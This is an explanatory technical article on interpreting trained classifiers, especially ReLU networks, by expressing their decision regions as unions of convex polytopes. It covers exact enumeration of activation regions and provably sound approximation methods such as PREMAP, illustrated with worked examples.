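# Explaining trained classifiers by rewriting their decision regions as unions of convex polytopes

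## What does it mean to describe a classifier as a union of convex polytopes?

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. For example, a bank's classifier takes figures about an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". When an input consists of n numbers, called features, each possible input is a point in n-dimensional space, and the classifier divides that space into decision regions, one for each class. The "approve" region contains every input that would get that answer, including inputs that no applicant has submitted. Every input gets exactly one class, so the regions fill the space without overlapping.

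Anyone with access to a trained classifier can check how it labels a single input, but the shape of the whole region of inputs it assigns to a class is harder to see. In a neural network, that shape depends on thousands or billions of learned numbers, none of which means much alone. One way to explain the model is to write the region as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear inequalities that must all hold. Each set defines a convex polytope, so the region is a union of convex polytopes, or in logical terms, an OR of ANDs.

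### Halfspaces, polytopes and the formula

A linear inequality has the form w·x + b ≥ 0, where x is the input, w is a list of weights, one for each feature, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is a constant. The points that satisfy it form a halfspace, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more. A convex polytope is the set of points that satisfy every inequality in a finite list. "Convex" means that the straight segment between any two points in the set stays in the set. Each inequality whose removal would enlarge the polytope gives it one flat side, or face. Some authors use "polytope" only for bounded sets and call the rest polyhedra, but the distinction seldom matters here, so "polytope" here covers both.

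Many decision regions are not convex, and then no single polytope can match them. The classic small case is exclusive OR, where the answer is "yes" if one of two inputs is high but not both. Lippmann (1987), in *An Introduction to Computing with Neural Nets*, used it to show two classes that no single straight line can separate. Two polytopes settle the matter: one for "first input high and second low", another for the reverse. The general formula, which Sajjadi, Seyedhosseini and Tasdizen (2014), in *Disjunctive Normal Networks*, took as the blueprint for a trainable classifier, is

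region ≈ OR over i of ( AND over j of wᵢⱼ·x + bᵢⱼ ≥ 0 )

The index i runs over the polytopes and j over the inequalities of each one. An input belongs to the described region if it satisfies every inequality of at least one polytope. This condition is an OR of ANDs, which logicians call disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Ordinary DNF also allows NOT, but the geometric version doesn't need it because the points outside a halfspace form another halfspace, with the inequality reversed.

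### A loan example

Suppose a bank's classifier uses two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and that its "approve" region is exactly the union of two polytopes:

- high income: income − 40 ≥ 0 and income − 2 × debt − 10 ≥ 0
- low debt: income − 20 ≥ 0 and 5 − debt ≥ 0

In plain English, the classifier approves anyone who earns at least $40,000 and whose income exceeds twice their debt by at least $10,000. It also approves anyone who earns at least $20,000 and owes no more than $5,000. Suppose one applicant, Ana, earns $50,000 and owes $18,000, and another, Ben, earns $30,000 and owes $10,000.

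| Inequality | Ana (50, 18) | Ben (30, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| High income: income ≥ 40 | true | false |
| High income: income − 2 × debt ≥ 10 | true (14) | true (10) |
| Low debt: income ≥ 20 | true | true |
| Low debt: debt ≤ 5 | false | false |

The classifier approves Ana because she satisfies every inequality on the high-income list, even though she fails the low-debt list. Ben satisfies one inequality from each list but neither list in full, so the classifier refuses him. The approval region is not convex, because Ben lies exactly halfway between two approved applicants, one with income 20 and debt 5 and the other with income 40 and debt 15.

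To tell Ben why, the bank needs a description of the other region. Negating the formula and simplifying gives three polytopes: income below 20; income below 40 with debt above 5; and income less than twice the debt plus 10, with debt above 5. Ben falls in the second, so his reason is that he earns under $40,000 and owes more than $5,000. The descriptions of a model's two classes can differ in length.

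The more familiar box rules limit each feature separately, so unlike polytopes they cannot include the inequality that weighs income against debt. Boxes can only approximate a slanted edge with a staircase. Suppose incomes run from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50. Six boxes with a step at every 10 of income, plus the low-debt list (already a box), fill 92 per cent of the "approve" region. Those seven boxes need fourteen inequalities, while two polytopes describe the region exactly with four. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a network that predicts the risk of heart attack, whose answer depends on a relation between age and cholesterol that cannot be expressed by limiting each feature alone.

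### Approximations and their measures

Describing a real decision region exactly may take far too many polytopes, so much of the work in this field deals with approximations. An under-approximation lies inside the true region, so every input in it gets the class, but some inputs outside it do too. An over-approximation contains the whole region, so no input outside it gets the class. In the loan example, the high-income polytope alone is an under-approximation. The single polytope "income ≥ 20 and income − 2 × debt ≥ 10" is an over-approximation that wrongly includes some people, such as Ben.

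*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes approximations of both kinds and measures their quality by coverage, the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true region. Over the same ranges of income and debt, the true loan region has an area of 1,900. The high-income polytope has an area of 1,800, for a coverage of 0.95, and the over-approximation has an area of 2,000, for a coverage of 1.05. For a network, the true volume isn't known in advance, so *PREMAP* estimates it by drawing random inputs and counting how many land in the class. Coverage is meaningful only if containment is certain, because a polytope of the right size in the wrong place would also have a coverage of 1. *PREMAP* also requires that the polytopes of one description do not overlap, so that their volumes can be added. The two loan polytopes overlap where income is at least 40 and debt is at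 most 5, and separating them would take one more inequality.

Volume weights every part of the space equally, but applicants are not spread evenly. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the description and the model agree. If the bank drops the low-debt polytope and draws inputs evenly from the whole range, fidelity is 98 per cent. If 40 per cent of its actual customers earn between 20 and 40 and owe less than 5, fidelity measured on its customers is only 60 per cent. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution.

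Fidelity is also distinct from accuracy, which compares answers with the true labels, here whether people repaid. A description with perfect fidelity repeats all the model's mistakes. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) notes that the rules from one early method, KT, sometimes did better than the network they came from. That is welcome if the goal is a good classifier, but it also means the rules misdescribe the network on some inputs, because they can only do better where they disagree with it.

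Measuring the length of a description takes three numbers: how many polytopes it has, how many inequalities it has in all, and how many features each inequality uses. The loan rule has two polytopes and four inequalities, three with one feature and one with two. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a systematic review by El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), defines comprehensibility by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. That works for box rules, where each condition uses one feature. For general polytopes, it would count an inequality that combines all 13 inputs of the heart-attack network the same as "debt ≤ 5", because it ignores the number of features.

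### Networks that compute such formulas

The link between these formulas and neural networks goes back to threshold units, which were the building blocks of many early models. A threshold unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and outputs 1 if the result is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so each unit tests one halfspace. In *MLP Representational Capabilities*, Reed and Marks (1999) describe a construction they credit to Lippmann, in which units in the first layer test halfspaces, units in the second layer AND them into convex regions, and the output unit ORs those regions together.

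For the loan rule, the first layer has four units, one for each inequality. The second layer has two units, one for each polytope. Each adds the two first-layer outputs for its polytope and subtracts 1.5, so the result is positive only if both outputs are 1. The output unit adds the two second-layer outputs and subtracts 0.5, so the result is positive if at least one of them is 1. For Ana, the first layer outputs 1, 1, 1, 0, the second layer outputs 1, 0, and the output unit outputs 1. For Ben, the outputs are 0, 1, 1, 0, then 0, 0, then 0.

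A threshold network can thus represent any union of polytopes. Crespin (2013), in *Polyhedrons and Perceptrons Are Functionally Equivalent*, also proves the converse, that every threshold network's decision region is a union of polytopes. The first layer turns an input into a string of bits, each recording whether the input satisfies one inequality, so the inputs that share a string form a polytope. Later layers receive only the string, so the network gives every input in a polytope the same output. The region is the union of the polytopes whose strings lead to the output 1, however many layers come after the first.

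The proof also gives a method for finding the polytopes, but an inefficient one. With n units in the first layer there can be up to 2ⁿ strings, and Crespin warns that converting an arbitrary network can become intractable. Even for the loan network, the method produces three polytopes where two would be enough, because it splits the low-debt polytope at an income of 40.

In such a network, one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can produce some nonconvex regions, but not every shape. Some readers of the construction concluded that one hidden layer could produce only convex regions. Huang and Lippmann, in *Neural Net and Traditional Classifiers*, built counterexamples by hand, including regions in separate pieces, and suspected that one hidden layer might produce any shape, though they knew of no proof. Khalife, Cheng and Basu (2021), in *Neural networks with linear threshold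 activations*, prove that two hidden layers can represent every function that is constant on each piece of a finite division of space into polyhedra, and that one hidden layer cannot represent them all when there are two or more inputs.

Many current networks instead use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z), where z is again a weighted sum plus a constant. Like a threshold unit, a ReLU is off, meaning it outputs 0, on one side of a flat boundary. On the other side it outputs z itself, so later layers receive more than a bit. A ReLU network stacks layers of these units, computes one score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A modified version of the bit-string argument still works, because the network computes the same linear function plus a constant for all inputs that switch the same units on and off.

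### Rule extraction

Researchers began turning trained networks into rules in 1988, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed 81 methods from 89 papers. They found a burst of papers in the 1990s, a decline afterwards and a revival in recent years. Mark Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis, which Hailesilassie quotes, defined the task as producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior", and both requirements still apply.

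Methods that used the network's internals often treated each hidden unit as a threshold unit, either fully on or fully off, and searched for combinations of inputs that would switch it on. The search grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit. Other methods ignored the internals and fitted rules to the network's outputs. Most worked with discrete inputs, or first cut continuous ones into intervals, which leads to box rules. A minority produced oblique rules, whose conditions are linear inequalities in several features. Saad and Wunsch's HYPINV, for instance, expresses a network as ANDs and ORs of hyperplane conditions, which is essentially the formula above.

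### What the description promises

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the original classifier. It is readable, but nothing guarantees that it matches the original on inputs where the two haven't been compared. For this reason, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, object to using surrogates to establish that a system is safe. They derive their inequalities from the network's own weights instead.

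Describing a class as a union of polytopes makes a claim about every input in those polytopes, so a single input can refute it. Under Labbaf and colleagues' definition, a formula explains a class only if every input that satisfies the formula gets that class. To check a proposed rule, a solver searches for an input that satisfies the rule but that the network assigns to another class. If it finds one, the rule is wrong at that input. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds at every point it covers, including points where there is no data. The rule is then a sound under-approximation of the class's region. To show that it covers the whole region, the solver must also prove that no input outside the polytopes gets the class.

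The resulting rule can still be long. Woods and colleagues point out that a complete explanation with thousands of steps may be of little use to the person who asked for it, so they aim for the smallest set of conditions that still accounts for the decision. They delete every inequality that the others already imply, which shortens the list for each polytope but doesn't reduce the number of polytopes.

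## Why does a ReLU network already have an exact description of this kind?

The bit-string argument for threshold networks also applies to ReLU networks, with activation patterns in place of the bit strings. The inputs that share a pattern again form a polytope, and a few more inequalities define the part of it where the network predicts a particular class.

### From an activation pattern to a polytope

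Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, set out the derivation layer by layer. With two hidden layers, it goes like this:

1. Choose an activation pattern, which marks every hidden unit as on or off.
2. The first layer computes z₁ = W₁x + b₁, where each row of the matrix W₁ holds one unit's weights and b₁ holds the constants. A unit is on if its entry in z₁ is positive. The pattern therefore turns each first-layer unit into a linear inequality in x: entry > 0 for a unit marked on, entry ≤ 0 for a unit marked off.
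3. Under this pattern, the ReLUs multiply the entries of z₁ by 1 (on) or 0 (off). The layer's output is D₁z₁, where D₁ is a matrix with those ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
4. The second layer computes z₂ = W₂D₁z₁ + b₂, which equals (W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂). The brackets contain only constants, so each second-layer unit also gives a linear inequality in the original input x.
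5. The output layer computes the class scores W₃D₂z₂ + b₃, which simplify in the same way to Ax + a.
6. Class c wins where its score beats that of every other class k, so for each k the polytope needs the inequality (A_c − A_k)·x + (a_c − a_k) > 0, where A_c is row c of A.

Deeper networks repeat steps 3 and 4. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class stays the same.

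With n hidden units and K classes, each polytope has n + K − 1 inequalities. For some activation patterns, no input satisfies all the inequalities, so their polytopes are empty. Since every input has exactly one pattern, the remaining polytopes for class c do not overlap, and together they make up the class's whole decision region.

The inequality for a second-layer unit depends on D₁, so the same unit contributes different inequalities to different polytopes. Its boundary can bend where it meets the boundary of a first-layer unit. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such boundaries "bent hyperplanes". The boundary is flat within each linear region of the earlier layers, so every piece is still convex.

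### A network with two hidden units

Take a network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 3. Its hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), its score is f = 1 − h₁ − h₂, and its answer is "yes" if f > 0. For the input (2, 1.5), h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0, so f is 0.5 and the answer is "yes". For (3, 1), h₁ is 2, so f is −1 and the answer is "no". Two units allow four patterns:

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs with this pattern | f on these inputs | Where the answer is "yes" |
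|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x₁ > x₂ | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 0 < x₁ − x₂ < 1 |
| off | on | x₂ > x₁ | 1 + x₁ − x₂ | 0 < x₂ − x₁ < 1 |
| off | off | x₁ = x₂ | 1 | the whole line |
| on | on | none | – | – |

Only the first two patterns cover any area. The "yes" polytope for the first starts with seven inequalities: one from each unit, one from f > 0, and four from the sides of the square. Linear programming, the standard way to maximise a linear function under linear inequalities, can find the redundant ones. To test "x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0", the condition from h₂, we remove it and maximise x₂ − x₁ under the other six. The maximum is 0, so the other six already guarantee the condition and it is redundant. Inequalities must be tested and removed one at a time. The conditions from h₁ and h₂ are the same except on the line x₁ = x₂, so each makes the other redundant, but dropping both would lose a face. The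 conditions x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 3 are also redundant. Four inequalities remain, for a polytope with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 2) and (3, 3).

The other "yes" polytope is its mirror image. Together with the line between them, the two form the strip −1 < x₁ − x₂ < 1. The strip is convex, so a single polytope could describe it, but the exact list has two because the network's formula changes at x₁ = x₂ even though its answer doesn't. Removing redundant inequalities cannot merge them. The "no" region also has two polytopes, but they are triangles in opposite corners of the square, so no single polytope could describe it.

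Larger networks have other sources of unnecessary pieces. Hanin and Rolnick point out that many neighbouring regions can share the same linear function when a whole layer is off, because switches in earlier layers then do not affect the output.

### How many pieces there are

A network with n hidden units has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns. With one hidden layer and few inputs, the limit is much lower. Suppose there are 20 units and two inputs, so that each unit's boundary is a line in the plane. The second line crosses the first at most once. The crossing divides it into two parts, each of which splits one region, so the second line adds at most two regions. In the same way, the third adds at most three, and so on. Twenty lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, while 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. For d inputs the maximum is

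C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Hyperplanes in random positions reach this maximum. The two-unit network above falls short of it, with two regions instead of four, because its two lines coincide. When there are at least as many inputs as units, the formula gives 2ⁿ, so geometry no longer lowers the limit.

Arranging the same number of units in more layers can produce far more regions. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, and each layer uses two units to compute 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each new layer splits every linear piece in two. Ten layers, with 20 units in all, make 1,024 pieces, while a single hidden layer of 20 units makes at most 21.

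Hanin and Rolnick found that networks don't usually come close to such extremes. They proved that for random weights, under certain conditions, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (Tn)ᵈ/d! when n is at least d. T depends on the size of the network's gradients and the spread of its constants, and depth doesn't appear in the formula. They then trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in the plane. For 96 units, their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training. Training increased the number only by a small factor, even though memorising random labels should favour many regions.

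We can conclude little from these results about networks with many inputs. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, but counted regions only along lines and on two-dimensional slices of the input space. For a network with n units and more than n inputs, their bound is 2ⁿ regions per unit of volume, which rules out very little. Drammis and colleagues counted every region in the full input space of small networks trained to sort images of handwritten characters into 15 classes. Their largest networks, with two layers of 15 units, produced more than a hundred million regions, at least 9 per cent of the 2³⁰ possible patterns. When they divided 24 units among one, two or three layers, the deeper networks had fewer regions and were less accurate.

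### Listing every piece

Checking all 2ⁿ patterns wastes time on those whose regions are empty. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, add the units one at a time. They start with the whole input space as one region. For each new unit, they use linear programming to check whether its boundary crosses each existing region, and split the region in two if it does. When a layer is finished, they repeat the process for the next layer inside every region, using the linear function that applies there. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of regions and the number of input variables. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) applies a similar tree search to networks in which some connections bypass layers.

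A simpler method is to draw random inputs and record their patterns, but it misses small regions, so the resulting list can cover most of the volume and still be far from complete. Balestriero and LeCun compared the two methods on single layers with random weights, giving both the same computing time. Sampling found 96 per cent of the 631 regions with two inputs and 256 units, but only 35 per cent of the 386,566 with eight inputs and 128 units.

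Drammis and colleagues spread exact enumeration over 99 processors, with one task for each possible first-layer pattern. For one network with two layers of 15 units, the 32,768 tasks took 43 seconds each on average, or about four hours in all. Adding two units to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the running time by about ten. At that rate, two layers of 25 units would take the same processors about 45 years. Researchers are still developing parallel enumeration, and *Hyperlyve* (2026) combines it with exact certificates of stability for deep ReLU networks. Listing every region is still infeasible for most networks of practical size, though, and the alternative is approximation.

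### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presented OpenBox, an early attempt to explain networks in this way. Its main theorem covers any network whose hidden units apply a piecewise linear function, such as ReLU, which has two pieces. It states that once we fix which piece each unit uses, the inputs that match this choice form a convex polytope. The proof follows the derivation above. Each unit's weighted sum must lie in the interval for its piece, which takes at most two linear inequalities to express. The network is therefore equivalent to a list of polytopes, each paired with the linear classifier that applies inside it.

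OpenBox finds the activation pattern of each training input and adds a pair to its list whenever the pattern is new. This is fast, and every pair is exact, but the list leaves out polytopes that contain no training data. New inputs can add pairs later.

Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in the plane and found 266 patterns out of a possible 4,194,304. Two networks with ten hidden units each learned to classify small pictures of clothing. The one that separated ankle boots from bags had 78 patterns out of a possible 1,024, and the one that separated coats from pullovers had 23. These figures probably count only patterns that occur in the training data, so they can't be compared with full enumerations.

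They also trained versions of these networks with weights that were non-negative and mostly zero. In the version for boots and bags, one polytope contained 7,988 of the 8,000 training images, so the network was a single linear classifier for nearly all its training data. The task hardly required more, since ordinary logistic regression, also a linear classifier, labelled 99.7 per cent of the test images correctly. After they removed redundant inequalities, only two of that polytope's ten on/off conditions were left.

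Coats and pullovers were harder to tell apart. One polytope held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear classifier was right on 89.4 per cent of them, while logistic regression was right on 84.7 per cent of the full set. The same linear classifier would have been right on at least 88 per cent of all 8,000 images, so the network's gain can't have come mainly from setting a few difficult images aside, which is the explanation Chu and colleagues suggest. Their logistic regression was evidently not the most accurate linear classifier available.

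### Organising and merging the pieces

A plain list of polytopes is repetitive, because polytopes with the same first-layer pattern share all of that layer's inequalities. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) store the pieces in a branching diagram called a typed affine decision structure. ("Affine" means linear plus a constant, and "typed" means that each diagram has a fixed number of inputs and outputs.) Each node tests one linear inequality. The inequalities along a path define a polytope, and the path ends in the affine function for that polytope. Schlüter and colleagues build the diagram by running the network on symbols instead of numbers and branching at every ReLU.

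Two reductions make the diagram smaller without changing the function. One removes any test whose result follows from earlier tests, and the other merges parts of the diagram that compute the same function. To describe a class, Schlüter and colleagues add a final test, such as f > 0, to the end of each path and collect the paths that lead to "yes". The resulting description isn't always the shortest. For the two-unit network, the first test is x₁ ≥ x₂, followed by x₁ − x₂ < 1 on one branch and x₂ − x₁ < 1 on the other. These second tests differ and neither is redundant, so the strip still takes two paths.

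Subtracting one diagram from another also allows an exact comparison of two networks. Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks on a continuous version of exclusive OR, where only the four corners of a square have fixed answers. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all close to the centre of the square. As classifiers, the networks agreed at the centre and disagreed mostly along the borders between the classes. However, a diagram can be exponentially larger than its network, and the difference of two diagrams can have as many pieces as the product of their piece counts.

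Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, keep a plain list of polytopes P₁, …, Pₘ with their linear functions p₁, …, pₘ, which they call the regional format. They build it layer by layer and use linear programming to discard empty regions. From this list they can often write the network's output using only maxima and minima:

f(x) = maxⱼ minₖ pₖ(x)

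For each j, the minimum is taken over every function pₖ that is at least as large as pⱼ throughout Pⱼ. The formula is correct if the list has the lattice property, which means that for any two polytopes Pᵢ and Pⱼ, some function pₖ is at most pᵢ throughout Pᵢ and at least pⱼ throughout Pⱼ. If a list lacks this property, splitting some of its polytopes will provide it.

A maximum is positive exactly when at least one of its terms is positive, and a minimum is positive exactly when all of its terms are. The formula therefore turns the condition f > 0 into an OR of ANDs of inequalities pₖ(x) > 0, without any on/off conditions. For the two-unit network, p₁ is 1 − x₁ + x₂ and p₂ is 1 + x₁ − x₂. On P₁, p₂ is at least as large as p₁, and the reverse holds on P₂, so both minima are min(p₁, p₂). The answer is "yes" exactly when p₁ > 0 and p₂ > 0, so the strip is a single polytope. In general, the formula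 needs no more polytopes than there are pieces in the list, but using it requires computing the list first.

Preto and Finger tested 1,100 networks with random weights, and all but one had the lattice property. The largest list, with 1,852 regions, came from a network with five layers of ten units. Networks with ten layers of five units had at most 228 regions, but they also had five inputs instead of ten, so their shape may not be the only reason they had fewer. Preto and Finger expect the number of regions to become a problem for networks of realistic size.

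### Other classifiers

The derivation works for any network built from functions with straight pieces. Balestriero and LeCun list several such functions besides ReLU, including leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0, and max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values.

Decision trees are a simpler case. Each node in an ordinary tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. The decision region of a class is exactly the union of the boxes for its leaves, and a tree with 50 leaves needs at most 50 boxes. A random forest, in which many trees vote, also has an exact description. If we choose one leaf from each tree, the intersection of their boxes is either empty or a box in which the vote is constant. Ten trees with 50 leaves each have 50¹⁰ such combinations, although many of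 them will be empty.

Some other models also have flat boundaries. Logistic regression with two classes needs only one halfspace for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the class of the closest training example. With Euclidean distance, it needs at most one polytope per example, because the points closer to one example than to another form a halfspace.

Models with curved boundaries have no exact description of this kind, because a finite union of polytopes has only flat faces. No such union can equal a disk, for example. Networks with smooth units such as sigmoid or tanh generally have curved boundaries, and Chu and colleagues left them for future work. One can replace each smooth function with a chain of straight segments and apply the derivation to the new network. The result describes the new network exactly, but to say anything certain about the original, one also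 needs a bound on how far the two networks' scores can differ.

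## How can a shorter approximation be computed with a guarantee?

An approximation can merge or leave out most of the pieces in an exact list and still be proven to lie inside the true region (an under-approximation) or to contain it (an over-approximation). The PREMAP algorithm produces both kinds without first listing the linear regions. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) presented a version for under-approximations only, and Zhang and colleagues later added over-approximations.

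### The exact method as a baseline

Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compute a decision region by working backwards from the output. They start with the polytope of class scores where the chosen class scores highest. To pass it back through a linear layer y = Wa + b, they substitute Wa + b for y in every inequality, which gives another single polytope. At a ReLU layer with n units, they treat each on/off pattern separately, so one polytope can become 2ⁿ, and each of those must pass back through all the earlier layers.

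In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) describe a similar algorithm and trace the idea to much older work by Maire on sigmoid networks. They found that most pieces were empty in layers with many units. They suggest two quick approximations. Following only one non-empty piece at each layer gives an under-approximation, and replacing the pieces with a box gives an over-approximation. On a tiny network, the box method was about 100 times faster than the exact one, but coarser.

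*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing the region exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. A better exact algorithm would therefore help only to a limited extent.

### Two lines for each ReLU

PREMAP works inside a box that limits each input feature. Within the box, a unit's weighted sum z stays in some range from l to u. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always on, and if u ≤ 0 it is always off, so its output is linear in both cases. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and PREMAP traps its output between two lines:

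αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is convex, so it never rises above that line. The lower line is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. This holds for any α between 0 and 1, so the algorithm can choose a good one.

This technique is known as linear relaxation. PREMAP uses it to bound the class margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the score of a rival. To find a lower bound, it works back through the network:

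1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each unstable unit's output with one of its two lines. If the output has a positive weight, use the lower line. If the weight is negative, use the upper line, because a larger output then makes the margin smaller.
3. Write each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat step 2 until only the input features remain.

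Swapping the two lines gives an upper bound. The ranges l and u come from applying the same procedure to each hidden unit as if it were the output. The result is a bound that is linear in the input, holds throughout the box, and can be computed without enumerating the activation patterns.

Such bounds can be loose, as the two-unit network described earlier shows. With z = x₁ − x₂, its score is f = 1 − ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), and z runs from −3 to 3. The two upper lines, (z + 3)/2 and (−z + 3)/2, add up to 3, so the lower bound is f ≥ −2 everywhere. The lower lines give the upper bound f ≤ 1 − (α₁ − α₂)z. If α₁ = α₂, this bound is only f ≤ 1. If α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, it is f ≤ 1 − x₁ + x₂.

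### From bounds to a polytope

Let m_k be the margin over rival k, and suppose that linear relaxation has produced linear functions with L_k ≤ m_k ≤ U_k throughout the box. If a tie counts as a win, an input gets the class exactly when every m_k is at least 0. The guarantee then takes two lines to prove:

- If L_k(x) ≥ 0 for every k, then m_k(x) ≥ 0 for every k, so x gets the class.
- If x gets the class, then m_k(x) ≥ 0 for every k, so U_k(x) ≥ 0 for every k.

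Within the box, the inequalities L_k(x) ≥ 0 therefore define an under-approximation, and the inequalities U_k(x) ≥ 0 define an over-approximation. Each is a single polytope given by the sides of the box and one inequality for each rival class.

For the two-unit network, the lower bound of −2 is never positive, so the under-approximation is empty, which is valid but useless. The upper bound with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which removes one of the two "no" corners. The resulting polytope has area 7 and the true region has area 5, so the coverage is 1.4. With equal αs, the polytope is the whole square and the coverage is 1.8.

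Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a parking task. The input is a position in a square with sides of length 2, and the network assigns it to one of four parking lots, one in each quadrant. Lot 1 is the quadrant where both coordinates are between 0 and 1. The paper gives all three upper bounds for lot 1 but only two of the three lower bounds, omitting the one for lot 4. The table shows the values of these bounds at three points.

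| Bound on lot 1's margin | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, over lot 2: −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 | 1.42 | −0.14 | 2.42 |
| Lower, over lot 3: 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63 | 0.295 | −0.04 | −0.705 |
| Upper, over lot 2: −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18 | 8.565 | 1.95 | 7.565 |
| Upper, over lot 3: −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18 | 0.675 | 0.17 | −0.325 |
| Upper, over lot 4: −1.06x₁ − x₂ + 2.24 | 1.21 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

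At (0.5, 0.5) both lower bounds are positive, which proves that the network scores lot 1 above lots 2 and 3 there. Proving the same for lot 4 would require the missing lower bound. The point (0.5, 1.5) has a negative upper bound, so the network cannot assign it to lot 1. At (1, 1), where the four lots meet, both lower bounds are negative and all three upper bounds are positive. The point is outside the under-approximation but inside the over-approximation, so the bounds don't determine its class.

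These first polytopes are rough. The two lower-bound inequalities enclose an area of 0.64 in the square, and the third can only reduce it. The over-approximation has an area of 1.39. If the network's region for lot 1 is close to the true quadrant, which has an area of 1, the over-approximation's coverage is about 1.39 and the under-approximation's is at most about 0.64.

### Splitting the box

Wide ranges make the lines loose, so PREMAP divides the box into pieces and bounds each one separately. At each step, it picks the piece with the largest estimated gap between the polytope and the true region, splits that piece in two, and computes a new polytope for each half. It stops when the estimated coverage reaches a target or after a set number of steps.

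The union of the polytopes keeps the guarantee. For under-approximations, a point in any of the polytopes gets the class. For over-approximations, every input that gets the class lies in some piece and therefore in that piece's polytope.

PREMAP can split in two ways. Input splitting cuts the range of one feature in half. ReLU splitting divides a piece according to whether one unstable unit is on or off, which makes that unit exactly linear on each side. In the two-unit network, splitting on both units gives the exact description's two polytopes. Input splitting takes longer. Halving both features gives four squares with sides of 1.5. In the two squares off the diagonal, z never changes sign, so the bounds are exact. The other two squares need quartering again. After that, the lower bound is f ≥ 0.25 on the diagonal and the bounds are exact elsewhere. Input splitting therefore produces the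 same strip, but with ten polytopes.

On three small controllers, Zhang and colleagues needed far fewer polytopes with input splitting than with ReLU splitting, because one cut through the input box can make several units stable at once. They used ReLU splitting for images of digits, because inputs with hundreds of features have too many directions to cut.

To choose which feature to split, PREMAP tries halving each one and compares the resulting polytopes. Comparing their volumes works badly at first because the early under-approximations are often empty, as in the two-unit network. PREMAP therefore scores each option by how close random points come to satisfying the inequalities. On the controllers, this change reduced the average number of polytopes in under-approximations by 44 per cent and the time by 51 per cent. For ReLU splitting, PREMAP picks the unit that divides the piece most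 evenly.

ReLU splitting is harder in deeper layers, where a unit's boundary bends and no single inequality can describe it. Zhang and colleagues replace the boundary with a flat one, using linear bounds on the unit's z. They write that any linear function between the lower and upper bounds makes the polytopes disjoint. It does, but that isn't enough to preserve the guarantee, because the class bounds on the "off" side assume that the unit is off, and a flat boundary can leave inputs on that side that switch it on. A safe version would require the lower bound on z to be at least 0 on one side and the upper bound to be at most 0 on the other, and would leave any points in between out of an under-approximation. The problem doesn't arise with input splitting or with first-layer units, whose boundaries are flat.

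### Tightening the bounds

Within each piece, PREMAP adjusts the αs to make an under-approximation as large as possible or an over-approximation as small as possible. Finding a polytope's exact volume takes a lot of computation, so PREMAP estimates it by drawing N random points x₁, …, x_N from the piece and counting how many fall inside the polytope. A point is inside if every L_k(x) is at least 0.

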